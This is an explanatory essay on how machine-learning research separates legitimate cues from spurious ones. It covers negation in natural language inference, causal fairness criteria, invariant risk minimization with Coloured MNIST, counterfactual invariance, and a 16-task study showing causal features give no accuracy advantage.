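Language contains many cues that matter only in combination. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) studies them in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The paid workers who wrote the examples often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence, so "not" became a sign of contradiction. Researchers commonly list it as a spurious cue.

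Joshi and colleagues argue that "not" is very different from an irrelevant cue such as punctuation. A model shouldn't answer "contradiction" whenever it meets a "not". But if someone blanked out the word, even a careful human reader often couldn't give the right answer. They describe the difference with two probabilities. For a cue and a label *y*:

- The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that the label would stop being *y* without the cue, among examples that have the cue and the label *y*.
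- The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that the label would become *y* with the cue, among examples that have neither the cue nor the label *y*.

In an invented example, the first sentence is always "The museum is open on Sundays", the cue is "not", and *y* is "contradiction".

| Second sentence | Contradiction? | After removing or adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| The museum is not open on Sundays. | Yes | No |
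| It is not possible to visit the museum on a Sunday. | Yes | No |
| The museum, which is not large, is closed on Sundays. | Yes | Yes |
| The museum is open on Sundays. | No | Yes |
| The museum has a café. | No | No |
| The museum is popular. | No | No |
| The museum is near the station. | No | No |

Three sentences contain "not" and contradict the first sentence. Removing "not" changes the label of two of them, so PN = 2/3. Four other sentences don't contain "not" and don't contradict the first sentence. Adding "not" turns one of them into a contradiction, so PS = 1/4. Adding two exclamation marks to the end of any of these sentences wouldn't change its label, so PN and PS are both 0 for the exclamation marks.

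Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which is 3/4 for "not" and 1 for the exclamation marks. Both are therefore spurious to some degree, and PN distinguishes them. They also estimated PN on 20 real examples by having a language model replace the cue and then relabelling the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation and 0 for punctuation. The sample is tiny, but a larger one would be unlikely to reverse the order.

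The measure of sufficiency, PS, works less well on one of the paper's own artificial tasks. Each input is a row of ten numbers, and the label is 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the first two numbers match, or the number 2 appears somewhere. The 2 is supposed to be a cue that matters only in combination with the rest of the row. If a row has no 2 and is labelled 0, its first two numbers must differ, so putting a 2 after them always changes the label to 1. PS is therefore 1 and spuriousness is 0. By the same reasoning, PS is also 1 for the label 0, so the cue counts as fully sufficient for both labels. For cues like this, it is more informative to ask whether the effect of changing the cue depends on the rest of the input.

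Some researchers reject the distinction between "not" and punctuation. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses the proposal that every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label is spurious in language tasks. The proposal is a reasonable warning that no single word should settle the answer. But if we used it to decide what a model should ignore, it would put "not" in the same category as "!!", and a model that ignored "not" could not understand English.

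### What happens when researchers suppress each cue

Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction on RoBERTa-large, a language model, using a standard collection of sentence pairs. Their irrelevant cue was "!!", which they added to the end of the second sentence in a quarter of the examples, chosen so that 90% had the label "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. Their necessary cue was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first.

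When two sentences share many words, the first often implies the second, and the overlap matters to whether it does. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence removes the implication and some of the overlap. The estimated probability of necessity (PN) for overlap was 0.7.

In one experiment, researchers tried to erase each cue from the model's internal representation of the sentences. Their method repeatedly finds and deletes a direction in the representation from which a simple classifier can read the cue. After about 300 rounds, it had removed most of the information about word overlap, and accuracy dropped sharply on pairs with high overlap but no implication. Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy.

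This is good evidence that the model was using overlap, or something closely tied to it, to get answers right. The effect was smaller across all examples than on those difficult pairs. The result for negation is also less clear, because accuracy held up for much longer and then fell suddenly, by which time the repeated deletions may have damaged other information too.

In another experiment the researchers kept the cue but balanced the training data so that it no longer predicted the label, then trained on one group of examples and tested on another. Whether the test examples had the "!!" made little difference, but the amount of overlap made a large one. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the right answer was implication.

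Overlap didn't predict the answer in the balanced data. These models had trouble because high-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. So unequal performance across values of a cue doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut.

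Finding the cue inside the model isn't proof either. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could read each cue from the representation, with higher scores meaning easier. Balancing the data by dropping examples lowered the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, but the score for overlap only went from 3.5 to 3.6. A model that understands "not good" has to represent the "not" somehow, and the same seems to hold for overlap. The drop for "!!" depends on the method, though, since two other ways of discouraging reliance on the cue left its score at 42.9 and 48.5.

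Someone testing for shortcuts can therefore change an irrelevant cue and expect the same answer, but has to keep a necessary cue fixed and change the rest of the input, which can introduce new difficulties. On sentence pairs with high word overlap where the first sentence does not imply the second, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% when the pairs came from the standard collection and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS contains constructions that are rare in the standard collection, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". Some of the gap may come from this unfamiliar grammar, so a tester who used only HANS could easily overestimate the model's reliance on overlap.

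### Declaring a cue acceptable

Researchers who study discrimination face the same problem with personal data, and some make the judgement openly. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) starts with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The graph includes a protected attribute, such as gender, and a decision, such as college admission. People then label some of the variables between the two.

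A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". The standard example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher rate. If department choice is a resolving variable, it is acceptable for gender to affect admissions through it. A critic who agreed with the college on every admission figure might still reject that classification, perhaps because schools had steered girls away from certain subjects.

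A proxy variable, such as a person's name, is one that the protected attribute influences but that should not affect the decision. It stands in for the protected attribute, whereas the proxies in earlier examples stood in for the goal. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes to unlabelled variables. A sceptic objects to any influence of the attribute on the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. A benevolent observer allows any influence unless it passes through a proxy. A similar choice arises with image backgrounds. The questionnaire classed a flower behind a bee as spurious simply because it was outside the bee, which is consistent with the sceptic's view.

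Once people have chosen the labels, mathematics can do some of the work. Let *A* be the attribute, *P* a proxy and *R* the prediction. There is no proxy discrimination if

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p′*))

for all values *p* and *p′*, where "do" means that someone sets the proxy to that value. Suppose another feature is *X* = α*A* + β*P* + noise. The prediction *R* = λ(*X* − β*P*) then satisfies the condition, because the two β*P* terms cancel. The attribute can still affect the prediction through α*A*, which the benevolent observer allows. None of this algebra helps to decide whether *P* should have been labelled a proxy.

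We can't tell from data whether a cue belongs to the intended goal, because that depends on what people are willing to accept. A dataset only records how often things occur together. More admission records would give a better estimate of how department choice relates to gender, but they wouldn't show whether a college should accept that relationship.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that even when everyone agrees on the labels, data can fail to show whether a predictor respects them. They construct two causal models that produce identical data. Let *A* and the outcome *Y* each be 1 or −1, with both values of *A* equally common, and let σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

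- In the story where *X*₁ is a cause, *A* influences *X*₁, and *X*₁ then sets the chance that *Y* = 1, which is σ(2*X*₁). A by-product is *X*₂ = *X*₁ − *A*.
- In the story where *X*₁ is an effect, *A* sets the chance that *Y* = 1, which is σ(2*A*). Then *X*₂ is *Y* plus random noise from a standard bell curve, and *X*₁ = *A* + *X*₂.

Suppose someone observes *A* = *a* and *X*₁ = *x* in the story where *X*₁ is an effect. Knowing *A* gives odds of e^(2*a*) that *Y* is 1. Also knowing *X*₁ multiplies these odds by e^(2(*x* − *a*)). The product is e^(2*x*), which doesn't depend on *a*, so the chance that *Y* = 1 is σ(2*x*), as in the other story. The researchers chose the distribution of *X*₁ so that everything else matches too.

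The best prediction is *X*₁ in both scenarios. Suppose everyone accepts *X*₁ as a resolving variable. If *X*₁ causes the answer, the attribute reaches the prediction only through *X*₁, which is acceptable. If *X*₁ results from the answer, the best predictor has to combine *X*₂ with the attribute, so the attribute reaches the prediction by routes that nobody has accepted. The same records are compatible with both a fair predictor and an unfair one, and with both a cue that causes the answer and one that results from it, so training data alone can't always distinguish these relations.

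An experiment could distinguish the two causal stories, because if someone set *X*₁ by hand, *Y* would change only in the story where *X*₁ is a cause. The example also depends on two influences cancelling exactly, and many methods for inferring causes from data assume this does not happen. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors. Even a perfect experiment would only establish which causal story was true, and people would still have to decide which influences to accept.

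The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz define proxies without relying on a label of this kind. On their definition, as described in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic is itself causally linked to that outcome. Whether a given feature meets this definition is a factual question that evidence can help answer, but legislators and courts still have to decide which characteristics are protected.

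## Can causal invariance learning separate legitimate cues from incidental ones?

An experiment can show whether a cue causes the right answer, but designers often can't run one. For example, nobody can change a region's weather to see how it affects the harvest. Causal invariance learning instead uses data from several environments, such as regions, hospitals or warehouses, where conditions already differ.

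Causal invariance learning relies on the idea that causal mechanisms stay the same across places while other correlations vary. Rain makes wheat grow in much the same way everywhere. The number of lorries that farmers hire at harvest also rises with the size of the crop, but farmers hire fewer for the same crop where lorries are expensive. A comparison of two regions could therefore show that rainfall has the steadier relation to the crop. If every legitimate cue were as stable as rainfall and every incidental one varied as lorry hiring does, designers could use an algorithm to separate them.

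### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. It needs a target *Y* (here the size of the crop), a list of measured variables, and a note of which environment each example came from. The steps are:

1. List every possible set of the variables, including the empty set.
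2. For each set, test whether *Y* has the same distribution in every environment once the variables in the set are known. Reject the set if the data show a difference.
3. Report only the variables that appear in all the surviving sets.

Suppose two regions differ in rainfall and in the price of lorries:

| Variables in the set | Same distribution of crops in both regions, given these variables? |
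|---|---|
| None | No, because one region gets more rain |
| Rainfall | Yes |
| Lorries | No, because farmers hire fewer where they cost more |
| Rainfall and lorries | No, for the same reason |

Only one set survives, so the procedure reports rainfall. If both regions had the same rainfall, the empty set would survive too, so no variable would appear in every surviving set and the procedure would report nothing. It also reports nothing when all the data come from one environment.

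This caution allows a guarantee. Let *S*\* be a set that has the same relation to *Y* in every environment, and suppose each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a set that should pass. The reported variables belong to every surviving set, so they all belong to *S*\* whenever *S*\* survives, which happens at least 95% of the time. The direct causes of *Y* form such a set, provided that the environments do not differ in anything that acts on *Y* directly. Testing every set takes a lot of computation, since 20 variables already make more than a million sets.

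A set of variables can survive the test even if some of them are not causes of *Y*. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that the surviving sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of *Y* and none of its effects, under two conditions on the environments. For example, the set containing rainfall and the colour of the farmers' gates would survive. The direct causes alone are the smallest surviving set, so step 3 removes gate colour.

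Causal invariance learning also removes symptoms, which are effects and often legitimate cues. Suppose a cloudy patch appears on 80% of chest X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without, at every hospital. If 34.2% of a hospital's images show pneumonia, as in the Mount Sinai data, 81% of images with a patch show pneumonia. If 1.2% do, as in the NIH data, only 9% of images with a patch show it. Because this percentage differs between the hospitals, the test rejects the patch as a sole predictor. Rejecting it is reasonable in a search for causes, but a radiologist would be wrong to conclude that the patch is incidental.

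### From variables to pixels

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, and a photograph is only a grid of pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method that learns its own features. Its objective is to

minimize Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

on the condition that, in every training environment *e*, no other classifier *w̄* makes *R*ᵉ(*w̄* ∘ Φ) smaller than *w* does. The symbols mean:

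- Φ is the representation, a function that turns an input into features.
- *w* is the classifier, a function that turns the features into a prediction, and *w* ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then *w*.
- *R*ᵉ is the risk, the average error in environment *e*, and Σₑ adds up the risks in all the training environments.

Minimizing the sum keeps errors low, while the condition requires features on which a single classifier is the best choice everywhere. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the best use of a green background differs between the countries, so a representation that keeps the background should fail the condition.

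Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three quantities. *X*₁ has variance σ², *Y* is *X*₁ plus noise of variance σ², and *X*₂ is *Y* plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of *Y* from *X*₁ alone multiplies *X*₁ by 1 in both environments, while the best from *X*₂ alone multiplies *X*₂ by 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. This small difference is enough to identify *X*₂ as unstable. Invariant causal prediction would also reject *X*₁, because the variance of the noise in *Y* differs between environments. Invariant risk minimization only requires the average of *Y* given the features to stay the same.

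The condition is hard for a computer to enforce, so the practical version, called IRMv1, fixes *w* at the number 1 and lets Φ produce the prediction itself:

minimize Σₑ [*R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ*D*ₑ²] over Φ.

*D*ₑ is the derivative of *R*ᵉ(*w* · Φ) with respect to *w* at *w* = 1. It measures how quickly the error in environment *e* changes when all the predictions are scaled up or down slightly. If it is zero, a small rescaling brings no immediate gain. The weight of this penalty is λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

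### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of the method is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, then flipped it with probability 0.25 to get the final label, so the digit's shape predicts the final label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but it is usually wrong in the test.

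| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The second model's training did not specify that colour was the incidental cue. The model relied on colour much less because colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.

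The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used results from the test environment to choose the method's settings. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random for both methods, IRMv1 still did much better than ordinary training in the test environment. But choosing among these models using only the training environments would have led to one with a larger test error than a model that always outputs zero.

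The result also depends on colour matching the label at different rates in the two training environments. If the rate had been 85% in both, colour's relation to the label would have been as stable as the digit's and stronger.

### The colour of the drop zone

The same thing can happen in a warehouse. Suppose the company with the parcel robot runs two sites. On each trip, the robot chooses between two spots that are equally likely to be the drop zone, and each cue points to one of them. Site A paints its drop zones yellow. Site B paints them blue and uses yellow for other purposes. Some markings are worn or misplaced, so even a site's own drop-zone colour indicates the right spot only 95% of the time. The same contractor put up the shelves and lamps at both sites, and at both, a shelf's shadow usually happens to fall on the drop zone.

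| Cue | Right at site A | Right at site B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yellow marking | 95% | 50% | No |
| The marking in the colour this site assigns to drop zones | 95% | 95% | Yes |
| The shelf's shadow | 90% | 90% | Yes |

At site A, "the yellow marking" and "the marking in the assigned colour" refer to the same paint. An invariance method rejects the paint if it is described as yellow and accepts it if it is described as being in the assigned colour. If the designers record only the position of yellow markings and shadows, the method drops the paint that the company put there to guide deliveries and keeps the shadow, an unintended cue.

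Adding the assigned colour to the data doesn't remove the incentive to use the shadow. If the two cues make their mistakes independently, the robot's answer is 99.4% likely to be right when they agree and only 68% likely when they conflict. These figures are the same at both sites, so the combination also passes the invariance test. Using both cues gives a better estimate of how confident the robot should be than using colour alone, and training usually rewards that.

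A third site with different lamps would show that the shadow is an unreliable cue. But suppose that at a fourth site, staff have become careless and the assigned colour is right only 60% of the time. If the designers include this site, the assigned colour will fail the invariance test too. They should include it if they want a robot that copes with careless sites, but not if they expect the staff there to repaint the floor. The site's records are the same in either case, so the designers can't use them to decide.

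In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) state the shadow problem mathematically. They define γ, which measures how far the average values of the unstable features, given the stable ones, shift between environments. When γ is 0, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. In one type of problem, the amount of data needed scales as 1/γ², so doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. They add that a large γ is not enough, because environments can differ greatly in one respect and hardly at all in another. Sites A and B, for example, differ in how they use yellow, but ten more years of their records would not expose the shadow.

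### Can a better description solve the problem?

A defender of invariance could answer that "yellow" was a poor description and that the method was right to reject it. In physics, the length of a moving rod depends on who measures it, but the space-time interval, a combination of distance and time, is the same for every observer in steady motion. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) uses this example to argue that invariance is a better guide to truth than probability. Replacing "yellow" with "the colour this site assigns" is an improvement similar to replacing length with the space-time interval.

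This answer works for the paint but not for the shadow. Lopez-Paz, who also worked on invariant risk minimization, quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that finding the relevant features of a problem is equivalent to defining the changes that leave the problem essentially the same. If designers know that moving a lamp should not change the destination, they can work out that shadows are irrelevant, and vice versa, but they need to know one of these facts first. In physics, experiments can help to supply it, but in the warehouse it depends on what the company wants.

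Conventions pose a related difficulty. Lopez-Paz takes the link between invariance and objective facts from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who says that such facts hold whatever people believe or want. But the location of a painted drop zone does depend on what people believe or want, because the painted area is a drop zone only if the staff treat it as one.

Some of the confusion comes from terminology. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists names that researchers give to the part of an image that determines its label, including "causal factors", "intended factors", "stable features" and "invariant features", as if they were interchangeable. In the warehouse they are different. The shadow is stable across the two sites, but it neither causes deliveries nor is intended to guide them, while yellow paint is an intended guide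 at site A but isn't stable. The result of invariance learning depends on how someone describes the cue and which environments they sample, so invariance alone can't separate legitimate cues from incidental ones.

### Naming what should not matter

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, begin with the designers' decision instead of trying to discover it. The designers name a variable *Z* that should not affect the prediction. Let *X*(*z*) be the input as it would have been if *Z* had had the value *z*. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor *f* counterfactually invariant when a change in *Z* alone never alters its output:

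*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)), whichever two values *z* and *z′* are.

For example, if *Z* is the type of cuisine, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted opinion of a restaurant.

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each review, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what an invariant predictor's results must look like in ordinary data. The answer depends on whether the label causes the input or vice versa.

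In one of their examples, a viewer's star rating for a film shapes the text of the review, so the label causes the input. *Z* is the film's genre. Among reviews with the same rating, an invariant predictor must then give the same distribution of predictions for every genre.

In another example, the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful, so the input causes the label. *Z* is whether the review is positive. *Z* and the label may also share a common cause, such as product type, if books get more positive reviews than clothes and book buyers vote more often. In that case, an invariant predictor must give the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews overall, without first grouping them by label. If only data selection links *Z* and the label, the requirement is the same as in the film example.

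Enforcing the wrong requirement can make a predictor less accurate. Suppose 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films in a dataset have good ratings. A perfect predictor meets the requirement for film reviews, because it predicts a good rating for every well-rated film, whatever the genre. It doesn't meet the requirement for helpfulness votes, because it predicts good ratings for 80% of the comedies and 40% of the horror films, so enforcing that requirement would force it to make mistakes.

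The direction of causation is often debatable. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imaginary conversation between two students about handwritten digits. On one view, the writer had a digit in mind, and that intention caused the pixels. On the other, people chose the label after looking at the image, so the pixels caused the label. Both views seem reasonable, and a dataset can contain both kinds of label.

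Even when the direction is clear, invariance to *Z* can rule out good evidence. Veitch and colleagues note that a very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful. A predictor invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail that enthusiasm produced, even if using it would improve predictions everywhere. If the designers wanted to ignore only empty praise, enthusiasm was the wrong choice of *Z*.

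Likewise, the method discourages the robot from using the shadow if its designers name the lighting as *Z*, and from using the paint if they name the paint, even in a warehouse where the paint defines the drop zone. Veitch and colleagues accept that each analyst has to judge what counts as spurious, and their method helps to put that judgement into effect.

### Pizza, sushi and "not"

Designers can't identify the irrelevant features from their correlations with the label. Jacob Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* uses a toy grammar to show why. Each sentence in the grammar has three parts, as in "The pizza / was not / too greasy". The label is the sentiment, positive or negative, which depends on the verb and the adjective but not on the food.

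The grammar first chooses a food and a sentiment, with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The food therefore predicts the label well. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence never changes its sentiment, so the label is correlated with the food without being sensitive to it.

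The opposite can happen with "not". For a positive opinion, the grammar generates a plain verb and a positive adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). For a negative opinion, it generates "was disappointing" with probability β₋, and otherwise "wasn't delicious".

If β₊ and β₋ are both 1/2 and the two sentiments are equally common, all four kinds of sentence are equally common. Half the sentences with "not" are positive, and so are half the sentences with "delicious", so neither word on its own helps to predict the label. But adding or removing "not" reverses the sentiment of every sentence, so the label is sensitive to a word it is not correlated with.

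The grammar also shows that whether a cue passes an invariance test can depend on how the cue is described. Suppose β₊ and β₋ are both 0.9 on one website and both 0.6 on another, with equally many positive and negative reviews on each. A sentence with "delicious" is positive 90% of the time on the first site and 60% on the second, so an invariance test would reject "delicious" as a cue. The combination of "delicious" with a plain verb is positive every time on both sites and would pass. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject matter. English speakers know what "not" does, but correlations between single words and the label can fail to show it.

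### When unstable cues pass

A stable cue can be the wrong one, but invariant risk minimization can also accept cues that are not stable. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every environment and others have a relation that varies. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the representation is linear, the method is guaranteed to find the stable features only when there are more training environments than unstable features. With too few environments, its optimal solution also uses unstable features, because this lowers the training error.

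An invented example shows how unstable features can pass an invariance test. Two features are equally noisy at every site. For positive examples, they average 3 and 1 at one site and 1 and 3 at another. For negative examples, the signs are reversed. The best weight for each feature differs between the sites, so each fails the test alone. But their sum averages 4 at both sites, so its best weight is the same and it passes. At a third site where the averages are 3 and 3, the best weight for the sum would change, and the sum would fail. Ruling out two unstable features therefore takes three environments, and a photograph may contain thousands of such features.

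For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves correctly near the training environments and uses all the features everywhere else. On the training data, it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal predictor and achieves a nearly optimal score on the practical objective. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinary model and gets nearly everything wrong if the unstable correlations reverse. This proves that a good score on the objective doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere, though it leaves open whether training a real network would produce such a predictor.

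Kamath and colleagues found a failure in a much simpler setting. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two features, the digit's class and the colour. In one version, the digit matched the label 90% of the time everywhere, while the colour matched it 80% and 75% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The test errors were:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Full invariant risk minimization | 0.18 |
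| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Practical version, with the penalty fully enforced | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

In the calculation, the practical version relied on colour even more than ordinary training did. Its penalty only checks whether rescaling the predictions would help, and some rules that use colour pass that check. Adding more training environments in which colour was wrong less than 28% of the time would not have changed the result. The failure was milder when Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these rates, as the practical version and ordinary training did about equally well.

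They also proved a more encouraging result about the full method. Suppose a few adjustable numbers, such as the colour rate, describe all the environments, and the data depend on these numbers in a sufficiently regular way. Then almost any two different training environments are enough to determine which predictors are invariant across all the environments. Polynomial dependence is regular enough, because a polynomial's values on a short interval determine its values everywhere. Continuity alone is not enough, because the relation could change just beyond the training environments.

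*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two extra environments can be enough to identify a whole causal graph. The proof requires a graph without loops, fixed mechanisms, and a one-to-one relation between the observed variables and the underlying noise. Zhou and colleagues prove that for some problems, no fast algorithm can find the stable features, even though there is enough information to identify them. Their proof assumes that a related search problem is hard, which nobody has proved.

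### What the guarantees cover

Arjovsky writes in his thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), that generalizing to a different distribution is impossible without assumptions about the task. When its assumptions hold, invariant causal prediction limits the chance of reporting a false cause, even if nobody knows exactly how the environments differ. Under conditions that Veitch and colleagues specify, counterfactual invariance lets designers choose a model without data from the setting where they will use it, because the most accurate invariant predictor in training is also the most accurate invariant predictor in a new setting with the same causal structure and the same proportion of each label.

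*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives three conditions under which data can identify the true set of stable predictors. Leaving out a true predictor must make the relation between the predictors and the answer vary across environments. Adding a spurious predictor must do the same. Spurious predictors must also be unable to compensate exactly for an omitted true one. The shelf's shadow breaks the second condition, because adding it causes no variation between sites A and B. Designers worried about a particular cue can therefore look for a site where the cue's relation to the answer is likely to differ.

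Zhang and colleagues prove a broader guarantee. They assume that the features that determine the label, which they call core factors, do so in the same way in every setting. If a predictor depends only on the core factors and has the lowest possible error in training, it also has the lowest possible error in any new setting where the core factors take only values that occurred in training.

Suppose the company opens a site with red drop zones. The guarantee doesn't apply if the core factor is the paint's colour, because red is a new value. It does apply if the core factor is whether the paint matches the site's assigned colour, provided the robot can find out which colour that is.

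## What is gained and lost by discarding unstable cues?

Invariance methods are designed to discard any cue whose relation to the right answer changes between environments. This protects a system where the cue misleads, but loses any benefit the cue would have provided elsewhere. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the cue misleads and how harmful the resulting mistakes are.

### Seven ordinary bottles for every reversed one

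Suppose a machine sorts returned bottles into glass and plastic. Sorting by shape alone is correct 80% of the time at every site. Sorting by cap colour is correct 90% of the time at ordinary sites, but only 10% of the time at sites where the local bottler reverses the colours.

If a share *r* of all bottles comes from reversed sites, a machine that goes by the cap is right with probability

0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.1*r* = 0.9 − 0.8*r*.

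This is more than 0.8 when *r* is less than 0.125, so the cap is more accurate than the shape when fewer than 12.5% of the bottles come from reversed sites. For every 100 bottles, using the cap instead of the shape avoids 10 mistakes at an ordinary site but adds 70 at a reversed one, so it reduces mistakes overall only when ordinary bottles outnumber reversed ones by more than seven to one.

Suppose a mistake at a reversed site does *k* times as much harm as one at an ordinary site, perhaps because the reversed sites supply a furnace that plastic damages. Ordinary bottles then have to outnumber reversed ones by more than 7*k* to one, and the threshold becomes *r* = 1/(1 + 7*k*).

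| Cost of a mistake at a reversed site, relative to an ordinary site | The cap is the better guide while reversed sites supply fewer than |
|---|---|
| Half | 22.2% of bottles |
| The same | 12.5% |
| Twice | 6.7% |
| Ten times | 1.4% |

When some mistakes are worse than others, the threshold changes if the worse mistakes occur mainly where the cue fails. For example, a pneumothorax detector that looks for chest tubes misses untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is more harmful. Plastic among the glass may be ten times worse than glass among the plastic, but the threshold stays the same if both rules make these two mistakes in the same proportion at every site, because the average mistake is then equally harmful under either rule.

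Designers seldom know *r*. If they want to guard against the worst case, they should choose the shape, which is always right at least 80% of the time. The theory behind causal invariance offers this kind of protection. If they care about average accuracy, they need to know how often cues reverse in practice.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 datasets about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset is a table of features, such as age and occupation, with an outcome to predict, and each divides naturally into environments. For example, they trained models to predict income using data from the United States outside New England, then tested them on data from New England. They tested models that predict unemployment on people without a high-school diploma.

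With the help of published research, official sources and a medical practitioner, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus any whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain, or which the outcome may also affect.
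- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome, and it is hard to argue that they cause it.

In the diabetes task, a model uses 25 features to predict whether a person has been diagnosed, and the environments are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal, the last because a stressful marriage seems to raise the risk. Obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking are only arguably causal, because they affect the risk but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes are anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely. Health insurance is also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insured.

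For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 to 23 kinds of model with 50 settings each, and chose among them using only data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, allowing for the margin of error, both on new cases from the training environments and on cases from the new environment.

Causal features did not make accuracy steadier either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the training environments to the new one when models used all features than when they used only the causal ones. Accuracy fell less with the causal features in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because those models ignored their input and gave the more common answer every time.

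Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome. On their own, these predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. A feature that predicts poorly alone can still help to interpret the others, as the word "not" does in a film review.

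The causal features did poorly partly because there were so few of them. Two tasks about intensive-care patients had 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt counted five as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features often did little beyond predicting the more common outcome. The arguably causal features make a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, the fall in accuracy with these features was indistinguishable from the fall with all features. They still gave no advantage in accuracy.

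Algorithms were no better at choosing which cues to keep. Eight tasks had enough training environments to test invariant risk minimization and four related methods, and none of the five methods improved on ordinary models using the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction was practical on six tasks and identified a cause in only one.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. The few that clearly beat the full set were all in one task, predicting whether a student will solve a problem in an online learning program. All of these subsets lacked the feature that records which skill the problem tests, such as rounding. The skill is obviously a cause of whether the student succeeds, yet this was the only feature clearly worth discarding, and Nastl and Hardt could not explain why.

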